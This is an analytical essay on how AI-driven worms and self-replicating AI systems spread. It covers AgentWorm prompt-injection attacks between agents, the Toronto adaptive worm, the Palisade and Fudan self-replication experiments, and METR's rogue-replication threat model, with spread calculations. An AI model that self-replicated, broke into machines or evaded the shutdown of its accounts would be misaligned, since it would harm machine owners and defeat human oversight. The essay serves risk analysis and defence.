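Differences in agent software seem to be a stronger barrier, though attackers can adapt. Zhang and colleagues also tried AgentWorm on Hermes Agent, a separately developed program. Hermes's security scanner blocked the original versions every time. After the researchers rewrote the attack, it succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the equivalent attack on OpenClaw with the same model.

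Newer models can shrink the pool of susceptible agents. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained to find weaknesses in its models before release. Earlier OpenAI models are highly vulnerable to this attacker, while the latest ones have saturated the common robustness tests. But OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. A more resistant model may still follow a malicious instruction that nobody has tried yet, whereas the patch for Code Red closed the flaw that the worm used.

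The number of susceptible agents depends partly on how much an attacker spends. In the shared-document study, an automated search needed 109 test runs and less than $2 in model fees to find an attack that spread between GPT-OSS-120B assistants. For GPT-5.6 Luna, it needed 4,002 runs and about $199. The researchers stopped a search against the more capable Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost. By then, about a fifth of the runs were reaching a second assistant, a higher share than for GPT-5.6 Luna at the same point.

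## 2026: AI-driven worms that choose a different attack for each machine

Worms from Code Red to NotPetya carried a fixed set of attacks and could infect only machines vulnerable to at least one of them. An AI-driven worm uses a language model to examine each machine it reaches and work out an attack to suit it. It can infect any machine with a weakness that the model can find and use, such as an unpatched bug, a default password or a badly configured database. The hosts are computers and the AI is part of the worm, whereas in the attacks that spread between AI agents, the agents were the hosts.

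Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto, whose team built a prototype, told the news agency AFP in eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026) that owners could stop an older worm by fixing a known set of flaws, but that stopping an AI-driven worm would require anticipating every weakness a device might have. He also expects such worms to attack neglected machines that human hackers don't have time for, such as a rarely used laptop in a basement, and to use them to attack more valuable targets.

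### A pool that grows with the attacker's skill

Suppose a network has many kinds of weakness, each present on a random 5% of machines. A worm that can use k of these weaknesses can infect a fraction 1 − 0.95^k of the machines.

| Weaknesses the worm can use | Susceptible machines | Susceptible after owners fix one weakness everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 5 | 23% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 62% |
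| 50 | 92% | 92% |

Fixing one flaw on every machine ends the threat from the first worm but barely affects the last two. The pool of susceptible machines now depends on the attacker as well as the network, because a more capable model can exploit more of the existing weaknesses.

The table exaggerates the effect if the same neglected machines have most of the weaknesses. If the same 5% of machines have all of them, the pool stays at 5% however skilled the attacker is. The pool also can't exceed the number of machines the worm can reach, so depletion still limits the outbreak, though a skilled attacker can infect more machines first.

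### The Toronto worm

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested Papernot's prototype on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows systems and simulated household and office devices. The researchers planted at least one weakness in each machine. Some were documented software flaws, including the one that WannaCry used, and others were common mistakes such as default passwords. The worm used a freely available language model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor. In each of 15 runs, the researchers started the worm on one attacking machine and left it alone for seven days.

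| Stage | Machines, average of 15 runs | Share of the network | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the planted weakness | 31.3 | 95% | 82% |
| Broke in and gained full control | 23.1 | 70% | 44% |
| Started a working copy of itself | 20.4 | 62% | 88% of machines broken into |

The paper reports that the worm broke into 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. The 73.8% appears to be a share of the 31.3 machines whose weakness the worm had identified.

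The worm broke into machines with documented flaws and machines with general mistakes, such as reused passwords, about equally often (52% and 55% of attempts, when each machine counts equally). A software patch can't fix a reused password, so this result supports the claim that the pool of vulnerable machines includes more than those running unpatched software. Most failed attempts were due to errors in the attack code the model wrote, not a poor choice of attack. Guan and colleagues expect better models to make fewer such errors.

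Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model was trained. The researchers gave the worm access to published information about these flaws, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. It retried machines that had resisted, so its eventual success rate was probably higher. If all 67 attempts came from the 15 main runs, and successes are counted at most once per machine in each run, the worm succeeded in 41 of 45 possible cases, which would mean that a failed attack usually only delayed infection.

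### Growth slowed as the easy machines ran out

The worm took about five days to reach half the network. Growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed. Guan and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the limited number of machines and the difficulty of attacking those that remained. If "reach" means running a copy of the worm, it spread to about 3.3 machines a day over the first five days and 2 a day over the last two.

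As Code Red ran out of new hosts, its copies wasted more and more probes on machines that were already infected. Copies of the Toronto worm wasted less effort this way because they shared information about which machines they had already infected. Their effort went instead into machines that were hard to break into, because the easiest ones had been infected first, as the most exposed people were with COVID-19.

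The early linear growth may partly reflect the test setup. All the copies in a run shared computing power that could handle about ten language-model requests at once, however many machines they had infected, so extra copies added little attacking capacity. The same happened with Slammer once bandwidth ran out. Outside the test, the worm would have to find machines able to run its model.

Even so, an AI-driven worm is likely to spread more slowly than Slammer, because it needs hundreds of model responses for each target. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) likewise expect an AI replicator on household devices to have a doubling time of days, though it could work out unfamiliar devices by itself. The slower spread gives people more time to respond, but they also have more kinds of weakness to fix.

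### What the test network left out

The prototype faced no antivirus software, active firewall or security team. Every machine could connect to every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. The most important limitation for estimating pool size is that every machine had a planted weakness. The susceptible share was therefore 100% by design, so the experiment can't show how large the pool would be in a real company.

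Outside experts made similar points in Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (2026). Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, called the network a "target-rich test environment" and said that even basic monitoring could have flagged some of the worm's activity. Bob Hutchins of Lipscomb University called the claim that the worm could target almost any device "technically correct and emotionally misleading", since any device with vulnerable software has always been open to attack. He still recommends prompt patching, strong passwords and a second login step. According to InternetUA's *Нова тактика кібератак* (2026), Dan Lahav, head of the AI security company Irregular, told The New York Times that there is usually a large gap between what people can build in a laboratory and what causes serious harm.

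Tom Vazdar of the Open Institute of Technology argued the opposite, telling Live Science that if owners patch one hole, the worm finds another. That is true only of machines with another hole. The 15 runs did not test his claim, because nobody patched anything while the worm was spreading.

Guan and colleagues had anticipated much of this criticism. They argue that the threat is real, even though the missing defences show how far the prototype is from a finished weapon. They also deliberately left out ways of hiding the worm, so a real attacker's version might be harder to detect. This is a good answer to doubts that such a worm can work, but it doesn't establish how many machines the worm could infect in a defended network.

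### A balance for the pool

For a worm that can use many weaknesses, the size of the pool depends on three flows:

change in the pool = newly susceptible machines − newly infected machines − newly patched machines

A machine can become susceptible when its owner installs flawed software or chooses a weak password, or when someone publishes a flaw that it has had for years. One of the flaws in the Toronto tests had been in most major versions of Linux since 2017. A machine can also become susceptible without changing, if the attacker switches to a better model. "Patched" here covers any repair that closes the last weakness the worm could use, including a new password.

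As an example, take a network of 100,000 machines, of which 50,000 are susceptible and 100 are infected. Time passes in rounds of ten days. In each round:

- Every infected machine attacks five others at random and infects any that are susceptible. Its owner then cleans it and fixes the weakness.
- Owners patch 15% of the susceptible machines that the worm has not infected.
- Some protected machines become susceptible because of new weaknesses.

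At a rate of 15% per round, owners patch half the machines in about 43 days. That was the median time to patch in Verizon's 2026 data breach report, up from 32 days in the previous edition (Tenable, 2026). The other numbers are invented for illustration.

At the start, half the attacks hit susceptible machines, so R is 2.5. R falls below 1 when fewer than 20,000 machines are susceptible. The two cases in the table differ only in how fast new weaknesses arrive.

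| | Slow arrival | Fast arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Newly susceptible machines per round | 1,500 | 7,500 |
| Long-run pool if there were no worm | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Most machines infected at once | 2,500 | 14,200 |
| Infected after 200 days | about 1 | 5,800 |
| Total infections in 200 days | 15,000 | 104,000 |

When arrival is slow, the pool falls below 20,000 after about 60 days, and the number of infected machines then shrinks until almost none are left. Patching causes most of the pool's decline. In those 60 days owners patch about 31,000 machines, while the worm infects about 8,000.

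When new weaknesses arrive quickly, the pool also falls below 20,000, after about 80 days, and infections drop from 14,200 to 2,900. But the new weaknesses then refill the pool, as births did for measles, and infections rise again, eventually settling at about 4,850 machines per round. Within 200 days, reinfections bring total infections above the number of machines, as they eventually would in the AgentWorm forecast.

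Faster patching would also end the second outbreak. Owners would need to patch more than 37.5% of the remaining pool each round, which means cutting the median time to patch from 43 days to less than about 15. In the long run, the pool would stay below 20,000, even with 7,500 machines becoming susceptible each round.

The example assumes that owners fix the weakness whenever they clean a machine. If they only remove the worm, the machine is immediately susceptible again, as rebooted machines were during Code Red. Guan and colleagues note that surviving copies of their worm could reinfect cleaned machines.

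### How fast new weaknesses arrive

Nobody has measured how many machines become susceptible to an AI-driven worm each day. The nearest figure is the number of newly recorded software flaws, which has risen sharply. Cisco Talos, a security research group, counted 48,196 in 2025. In July 2026, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported that the forecast for the whole year had risen to about 66,000, partly because people were using AI to find flaws. By 9 November, the year's count had already reached 93,450, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

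Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* identified 495 flaws first known to have been exploited in the first half of 2026. That was 1.4% of the number recorded, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Among flaws found with AI tools, the share was 1.3%, or 14 of 1,061. The report also found that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025. On this evidence, the number of recorded flaws has grown much faster than the number that make machines unsafe in practice.

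Less reassuringly, the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

The 1.4% also mostly reflects the choices of human attackers, who have limited time and concentrate on flaws that open up many valuable machines. If an AI-driven worm can try a rare flaw with almost no extra effort, it may use flaws that people would ignore. The figure also leaves out weak passwords and configuration mistakes. For an AI-driven worm, 1.4% is therefore probably closer to a lower limit than to an estimate, but no outbreak has occurred that could confirm this.

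A newly recorded flaw may be years old. When it is published, attackers learn about it, but owners also learn what to fix. A burst of discoveries can therefore enlarge the pool for a few months and leave it smaller afterwards, if people write and install the patches.

### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how hard it can be to fix software flaws as fast as they are found. Since April 2026 the company has given selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software, and it reports flaws in open-source projects to their maintainers. By 2 November its public records listed 37,966 findings, of which VulnCheck found only 217 marked as fixed. In the previous two months the total had grown by almost 12,000, and the number marked as fixed had grown by 15.

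Of the 5,276 findings that count as real and distinct flaws in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), 217, or about 4%, were fixed. Maintainers had received reports of another 4,866 with no recorded fix, and 193 were still waiting to be reported. The share is calculated from these 5,276 flaws rather than all 37,966 findings because most of the findings are not confirmed flaws.

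Even some of the 5,276 may not be real. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had assessed or begun to assess, he rejected 19 and confirmed six as minor flaws. Checking reports and writing fixes both take people's time. By October, Anthropic's staff had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws.

The count of fixes is probably too low as well. Garrity (2026) pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that in September Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings while its detailed ledger showed 202. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), the company had confirmed 629 patched findings by the end of November, against 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, which would be about one in eight.

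The public figures also leave out flaws that companies find and fix in their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes. There may be many of these. In an early update on the project, Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

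An unfixed finding known only to Anthropic and the maintainer doesn't put a machine in the pool until an attacker finds the same flaw. Others do seem to be finding these flaws. As of September, maintainers had patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them. The number marked as duplicates then rose from two to 1,670 by November, which Garrity takes as a sign that other people are making the same discoveries.

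Once the maintainer releases a fix, owners still have to install it. If they patch at a steady rate, with a median time of 43 days, only about 8% of machines would have the patch after five days, the time the Toronto worm needed to reach half its network. Nearly all the vulnerable machines would still be open to a worm that could use newly published flaws.

AI could speed up both the discovery of weaknesses and their repair. David Lie, a Toronto professor who knew the work but did not take part in it, told Scientific American (*Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*) that the abilities an attacker uses to find weaknesses can also help fix them. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their prototype to find and patch weaknesses before an attacker arrives. The same technology would then increase both the number of machines that become susceptible and the number that owners patch.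 Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI has so far sped up discovery more than repair, at least in open-source software.

### More attackers, more outbreaks

AI can also increase the total damage by causing more outbreaks, even if no single pool of vulnerable machines gets larger, because depletion limits the size of each outbreak but not how many occur. Ten worms that each infect all of a separate pool of 100,000 machines cause as many infections as one worm that infects a pool of a million.

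Halstead and Righetti examined this risk in the GovAI report that also estimated the damage from WannaCry and NotPetya. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security later made this much harder, and states carried out the recent major attacks. The main obstacle now is the need for what the report calls an elite exploit, one that, like EternalBlue, spreads without user action, gives extensive control over a machine and works on widely used software. If AI made these exploits easier to develop, many more people might launch worms.

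Between July 2025 and January 2026, they worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records. Respondents compared a world in which AI stopped improving with one in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. By default, they were to assume that anyone could download the AI models and that the models had no safeguards.

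In the second world, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 was about three times as high. Expected damage from all such worms that year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. In the report's own risk model, which counts only the first major worm, expected damage rose by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

These figures are rough because each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents. They had all read an early version of the report, so their answers are not independent of its arguments. The estimates are also conditional on AI reaching this level, and the survey didn't ask how likely that was in 2026. The median expert expected it in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates are too late, because Anthropic has since developed Mythos, which was much better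 at turning flaws into working attacks.

The worms in the survey need not contain an AI. A hacker could use AI to develop one powerful attack and then release an ordinary worm that relies on it. Each such worm could infect only machines with the flaw it exploits, and it could spread as fast as WannaCry or faster. Patching that flaw would stop the worm, but not a later one that used a different flaw. Several AI-driven worms like the Toronto one would instead compete for many of the same machines, as Code Red and Code Red II did. The first outbreak would then leave fewer hosts for the second, as long as owners fixed the weaknesses and no new weaknesses replaced them.

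The survey also asked about giving trusted defenders access to a new model four months before its public release. With a median patching time of 43 days, owners could patch about 86% of machines in those four months if the patch were ready on the first day. The median respondent expected the policy to reduce the risk, but several doubted that four months would be enough. The Glasswing records give their doubts some support, since most of the flaws Anthropic had reported by early September still had no recorded fix two months later.

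## 2024 to 2026: AI systems that need machines able to run them

Slammer was 404 bytes long, and any machine it could break into was powerful enough to run it. An AI system that carries its own language model from machine to machine needs far more powerful machines. One model that researchers used in tests of such systems in 2026 takes up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times as much as Slammer, and runs on two Nvidia H100s, graphics processors made for data centres.

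The susceptible pool of such a system consists of the machines that it can enter and that are also able to run it. A machine that it can enter but that can't run it can still lose its data, but won't host a copy that attacks others. The Toronto worm has the same limit, because it runs its model on the graphics processors of machines it infects, as Clark notes in *Import AI 467*.

### Copying without breaking in

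The earliest experiments tested only whether AI systems could copy themselves. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that systems built on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B could make working copies of themselves. The copies ran on the same computer as the original, where everything the model needed was already installed, so the systems did not have to find or enter a second machine.

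The same group, at Fudan University in Shanghai, then gave 32 systems ten trials each. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) report in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that eleven could copy themselves, including some whose models had only 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). OpenAI and Google DeepMind had judged the risk of self-replication minimal for o3-mini and Gemini, and the group says it followed the same evaluation protocol.

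The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 RepliBench tests divided self-replication into steps: obtaining resources, stealing a model's files, installing them on new computers and staying there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. But the institute scored each task separately, and a system with an independent 80% chance of completing each of four steps would complete all four only 41% of the time.

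### From 6% to 81%

Air and colleagues, of the AI safety group Palisade Research, combined the steps. They told a model to break into a second machine through a web application with one planted flaw, find the login details stored there, copy a language model to that machine and start it. They counted a run as successful if the copy answered a request.

| Model giving the commands | Runs without a refusal | Gained full control of the target | Produced a working copy |
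|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |

The rise from 6% to 81% took nine months. It happened because versions after Claude Opus 4 were much better at moving the files and getting a model to run on an unfamiliar machine. None of it came from better hacking, since Claude Opus 4 already took over the target in every run.

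The Claude models installed Qwen3.5-122B rather than copies of themselves, because they had no access to their own files. An outbreak that Claude started this way would continue at Qwen's success rate, which was 19% against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. Each target had a different kind of flaw. Qwen also refused in 77 of its first 124 runs. If refusals count as failures, its success rate against the first target falls from 19% to 7%, although an attacker could train the refusals out of the model because its files are public.

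In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B did copy itself across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It made three copies in 2 hours 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. But the researchers had set up each machine in advance to point to the next target.

Every target also had a suitable graphics processor, enough disk space and no firewall or intrusion detection. The experiment therefore shows that models can use machines that are both vulnerable and able to run them, but not how many such machines exist. Air and colleagues think that few internet-facing servers have the right processors, and that finding vulnerable ones is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

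### Moving 119 gigabytes

Large files are slow to move and easy to notice. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, cites their size as one reason current models would struggle to copy themselves out of a company. Each copy in the Palisade tests took 30 to 60 minutes. Sending 119 gigabytes in half an hour requires about 530 megabits a second, which is realistic between data centres. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would need about 13 hours.

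Defenders could also notice the network scanning, the new software and a graphics processor that is suddenly busy. Air and colleagues reply that AI companies move large models all the time. Their agents used several transfer methods, and some downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, so the infected machine did not have to send it. The researchers also cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

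When Qwen3.5-122B had to launch the next attack by itself, it succeeded in 2 of 32 runs. At that rate, an infected machine making one attempt an hour for ten days would still produce about 15 new copies, but only if it could find 240 suitable targets.

A 119-gigabyte overnight download would look odd on a small firm's web server, but that server probably couldn't run the model anyway. The machines that can run it are often in places where such downloads are routine, so the size of the transfer protects them less.

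### Two machines in a hundred

Suppose an AI can enter any of 100,000 machines, but only 2% of them can run its model, and it can't tell in advance which ones. Each machine that runs the model attacks ten others, chosen at random, each day. Every attack succeeds if the AI has not entered the target before. Owners clean an infected machine after ten days on average and fix the weakness that let the AI in.

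A machine that runs the model makes 100 attacks before its owner cleans it, and the other infected machines make none. The average infected machine therefore infects 0.02 × 100 = 2 others while the pool is full, so R0 is 2.

| Share of machines that can run the model | R0 | Early doubling time | Machines entered by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | under 2 hours | nearly 100,000 |
| 5% | 5 | 1.7 days | 99,000 |
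| 2% | 2 | 7 days | 80,000 |
| 1% | 1 | no growth | no large outbreak |

In the last row, the outbreak fails because too few machines have the computing power to run the model, even though almost all the vulnerable machines are still uninfected. The outbreak can grow only if the share of machines able to run the model, multiplied by the attacks per day and the days before cleaning, is more than 1.

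A larger pool of vulnerable machines can even prevent this kind of outbreak. If another 100,000 machines became vulnerable but none could run the model, the share able to run it would fall from 2% to 1%. The AI would then waste so many attacks on weak machines that it would stop spreading.

An AI that can recognise suitable hardware from outside avoids this. Suppose it attacks the 2,000 capable machines first and nobody cleans them. At ten attacks a day from each, it controls nearly all of them in a little over a day. It can then make 20,000 attacks a day but no more, and 98,000 vulnerable machines remain. Growth becomes linear, and if the copies divide the targets among themselves, attacking the rest takes about five days.

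At one attack a day, capturing the capable machines takes about 12 days, and capturing the others takes another 49. If owners patch half of the remaining machines every 43 days, the median time in Verizon's report, they protect about 26,000 of the 98,000 during the second stage. At ten attacks a day, they protect fewer than 4,000.

### Fifteen television boxes

Machines too weak to run a model alone can still host it if it is split among them. Zhou and Freeman, of Anthropic, tried this with 15 off-brand Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, and the researchers divided Gemma 4, a 26-billion-parameter model, among them by hand. Each box did two of the model's successive layers of calculation and passed the result on.

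Even at half a byte per parameter, the model takes up about 13 gigabytes, too much for any single box. These boxes therefore add to the pool of machines able to run the model only if it is split across them, with every 15 boxes counting as one host. Zhou and Freeman give the example of Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices at its peak. In groups of 15, those devices could run about 133,000 copies.

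Those copies would be very slow. The 15 boxes together produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, 133,000 copies on the two million devices would produce about 52,000 tokens a second. 华尔街见闻 gives a higher total of 80,000, equal to about 40 H100 data-centre processors. On either figure, it would take tens of thousands of boxes to match one H100.

One group would need about 43 hours to work out an attack that takes 300 responses of 200 tokens each. It has to capture 15 more boxes to copy itself once, which would take almost four weeks if every box needed a new attack. If all 15 were the same model and one attack worked on them all, the group could finish in about two days, plus the time to copy the files. Zhou and Freeman's expected doubling time of days is therefore more plausible where many identical devices share a flaw.

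Such devices exist in large numbers. ThreatRoundup's *GreedyRat Turns Cheap Android TV Boxes Into a Bandwidth Black Market* (2026) describes a criminal network of hijacked boxes. In September, the security research group XLab found more than 450,000 active devices on one of the network's accounts.

Running a model this way would be harder in homes than in the laboratory, where the 15 boxes shared a local network. Few households own 15, so a group would have to span several homes. If each handover between homes took a tenth of a second, a token would take about 4.1 seconds instead of 2.6. The group would also need spares, because boxes get switched off. If each is on 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are on together only 46% of the time.

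### Small models as hosts' software

Zhou and Freeman tested separately whether AI could do the installing. Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, got another small model running on eight of nine types of hardware, including a Mac and a hobbyist's circuit board. In another test, the larger GLM-5.2 tried to spread an 8-billion-parameter model through eight emulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other.

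The devices had an open debugging port that required no login, so GLM-5.2 did not need to break in. Saxton notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026) that Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound for this reason and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". As with Claude and Qwen, the system that did the spreading was more capable than the model it installed. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Zhou and Freeman projected that such models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

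A model small enough to run on one cheap device is still much weaker. Saxton put a 1-billion-parameter model on the 4-gigabyte computer that runs his house and allowed it to control three devices. It tried to switch on a garage light, which was not one of the three and did not exist. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates the trade-off. A smaller model can run on more machines but can work out how to break into fewer.

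### Agents that use someone else's model

An agent can spread to another machine without copying its model. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that OpenClaw and similar agents consist of text files totaling about 50 kilobytes. A commenter on the essay expects early agents of this kind to send their requests to a leading commercial model over the internet. Any machine that can run the agent program could then be a host, and the transfer would be about two million times smaller than Qwen's.

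The company that runs the model then becomes the limit. It can close the account that pays for the requests, which would stop every copy using that account at once, wherever they are. An AI running on captured TV boxes has no central point where it can be stopped, which is why Zhou and Freeman think it would be hard to shut down.

### Paying for computers

An AI system could also rent computers, in which case it would need no vulnerable machines and patching would not affect it. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined agents that nobody controls and that earn money to obtain hardware. It found no decisive barrier to their reaching a scale equivalent to thousands or millions of people. METR had at first expected these agents to struggle to earn money, but concluded that even fairly weak ones had many ways to do so.

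Air and colleagues put the rental price of an A100, an older Nvidia processor, at $1 to $2 an hour, and one A100 can run Qwen3.6-27B. If each human-equivalent needed one A100, a thousand would cost $9 million to $18 million a year, and a million would cost $9 billion to $18 billion. A successful criminal business could probably afford a small population. The largest populations would need the income of a major company, and they would compete for customers and processors with legitimate firms that already have far more of each.

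R can also be calculated for AI systems that spread by renting machines. Suppose a copy earns $60 a day and pays $36 in rent, and starting another copy costs a week's rent in advance, or $252. Each copy saves $24 a day, so it needs 10.5 days to pay for another. If providers close accounts after an average of seven days, each copy funds 0.67 others and the population shrinks. If accounts last 30 days, each copy funds almost three.

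Falling earnings can stop growth even when machines are still available. As more copies offer the same service, or try the same fraud on the same people, each earns less. More demand for processors may also raise the cost of renting them. In this example, growth stops once each copy's income falls to $36 a day, however many vulnerable computers there are.

It is uncertain how well provider checks would work, because an agent could use a false identity, pay a person to open accounts, or look for a provider that does little checking. Checks are likely to work better against the largest models. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of processor memory, and a model that needs more has to run on several connected servers, which are harder to rent unnoticed.

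Captured machines could also earn money to rent GPUs, and a TV box too weak to run a useful model can contribute more computing power this way than through its own processor. XLab estimates that GreedyRat's operators earn about $70,000 a month, partly by selling the use of victims' internet connections. That would rent 24 to 38 H100s around the clock, at the $5 to $8 an hour that Air and colleagues give for two. Running a split model on 450,000 boxes would provide the equivalent of only about nine H100s, based on the ratio in Zhou and Freeman's Kimwolf estimate.
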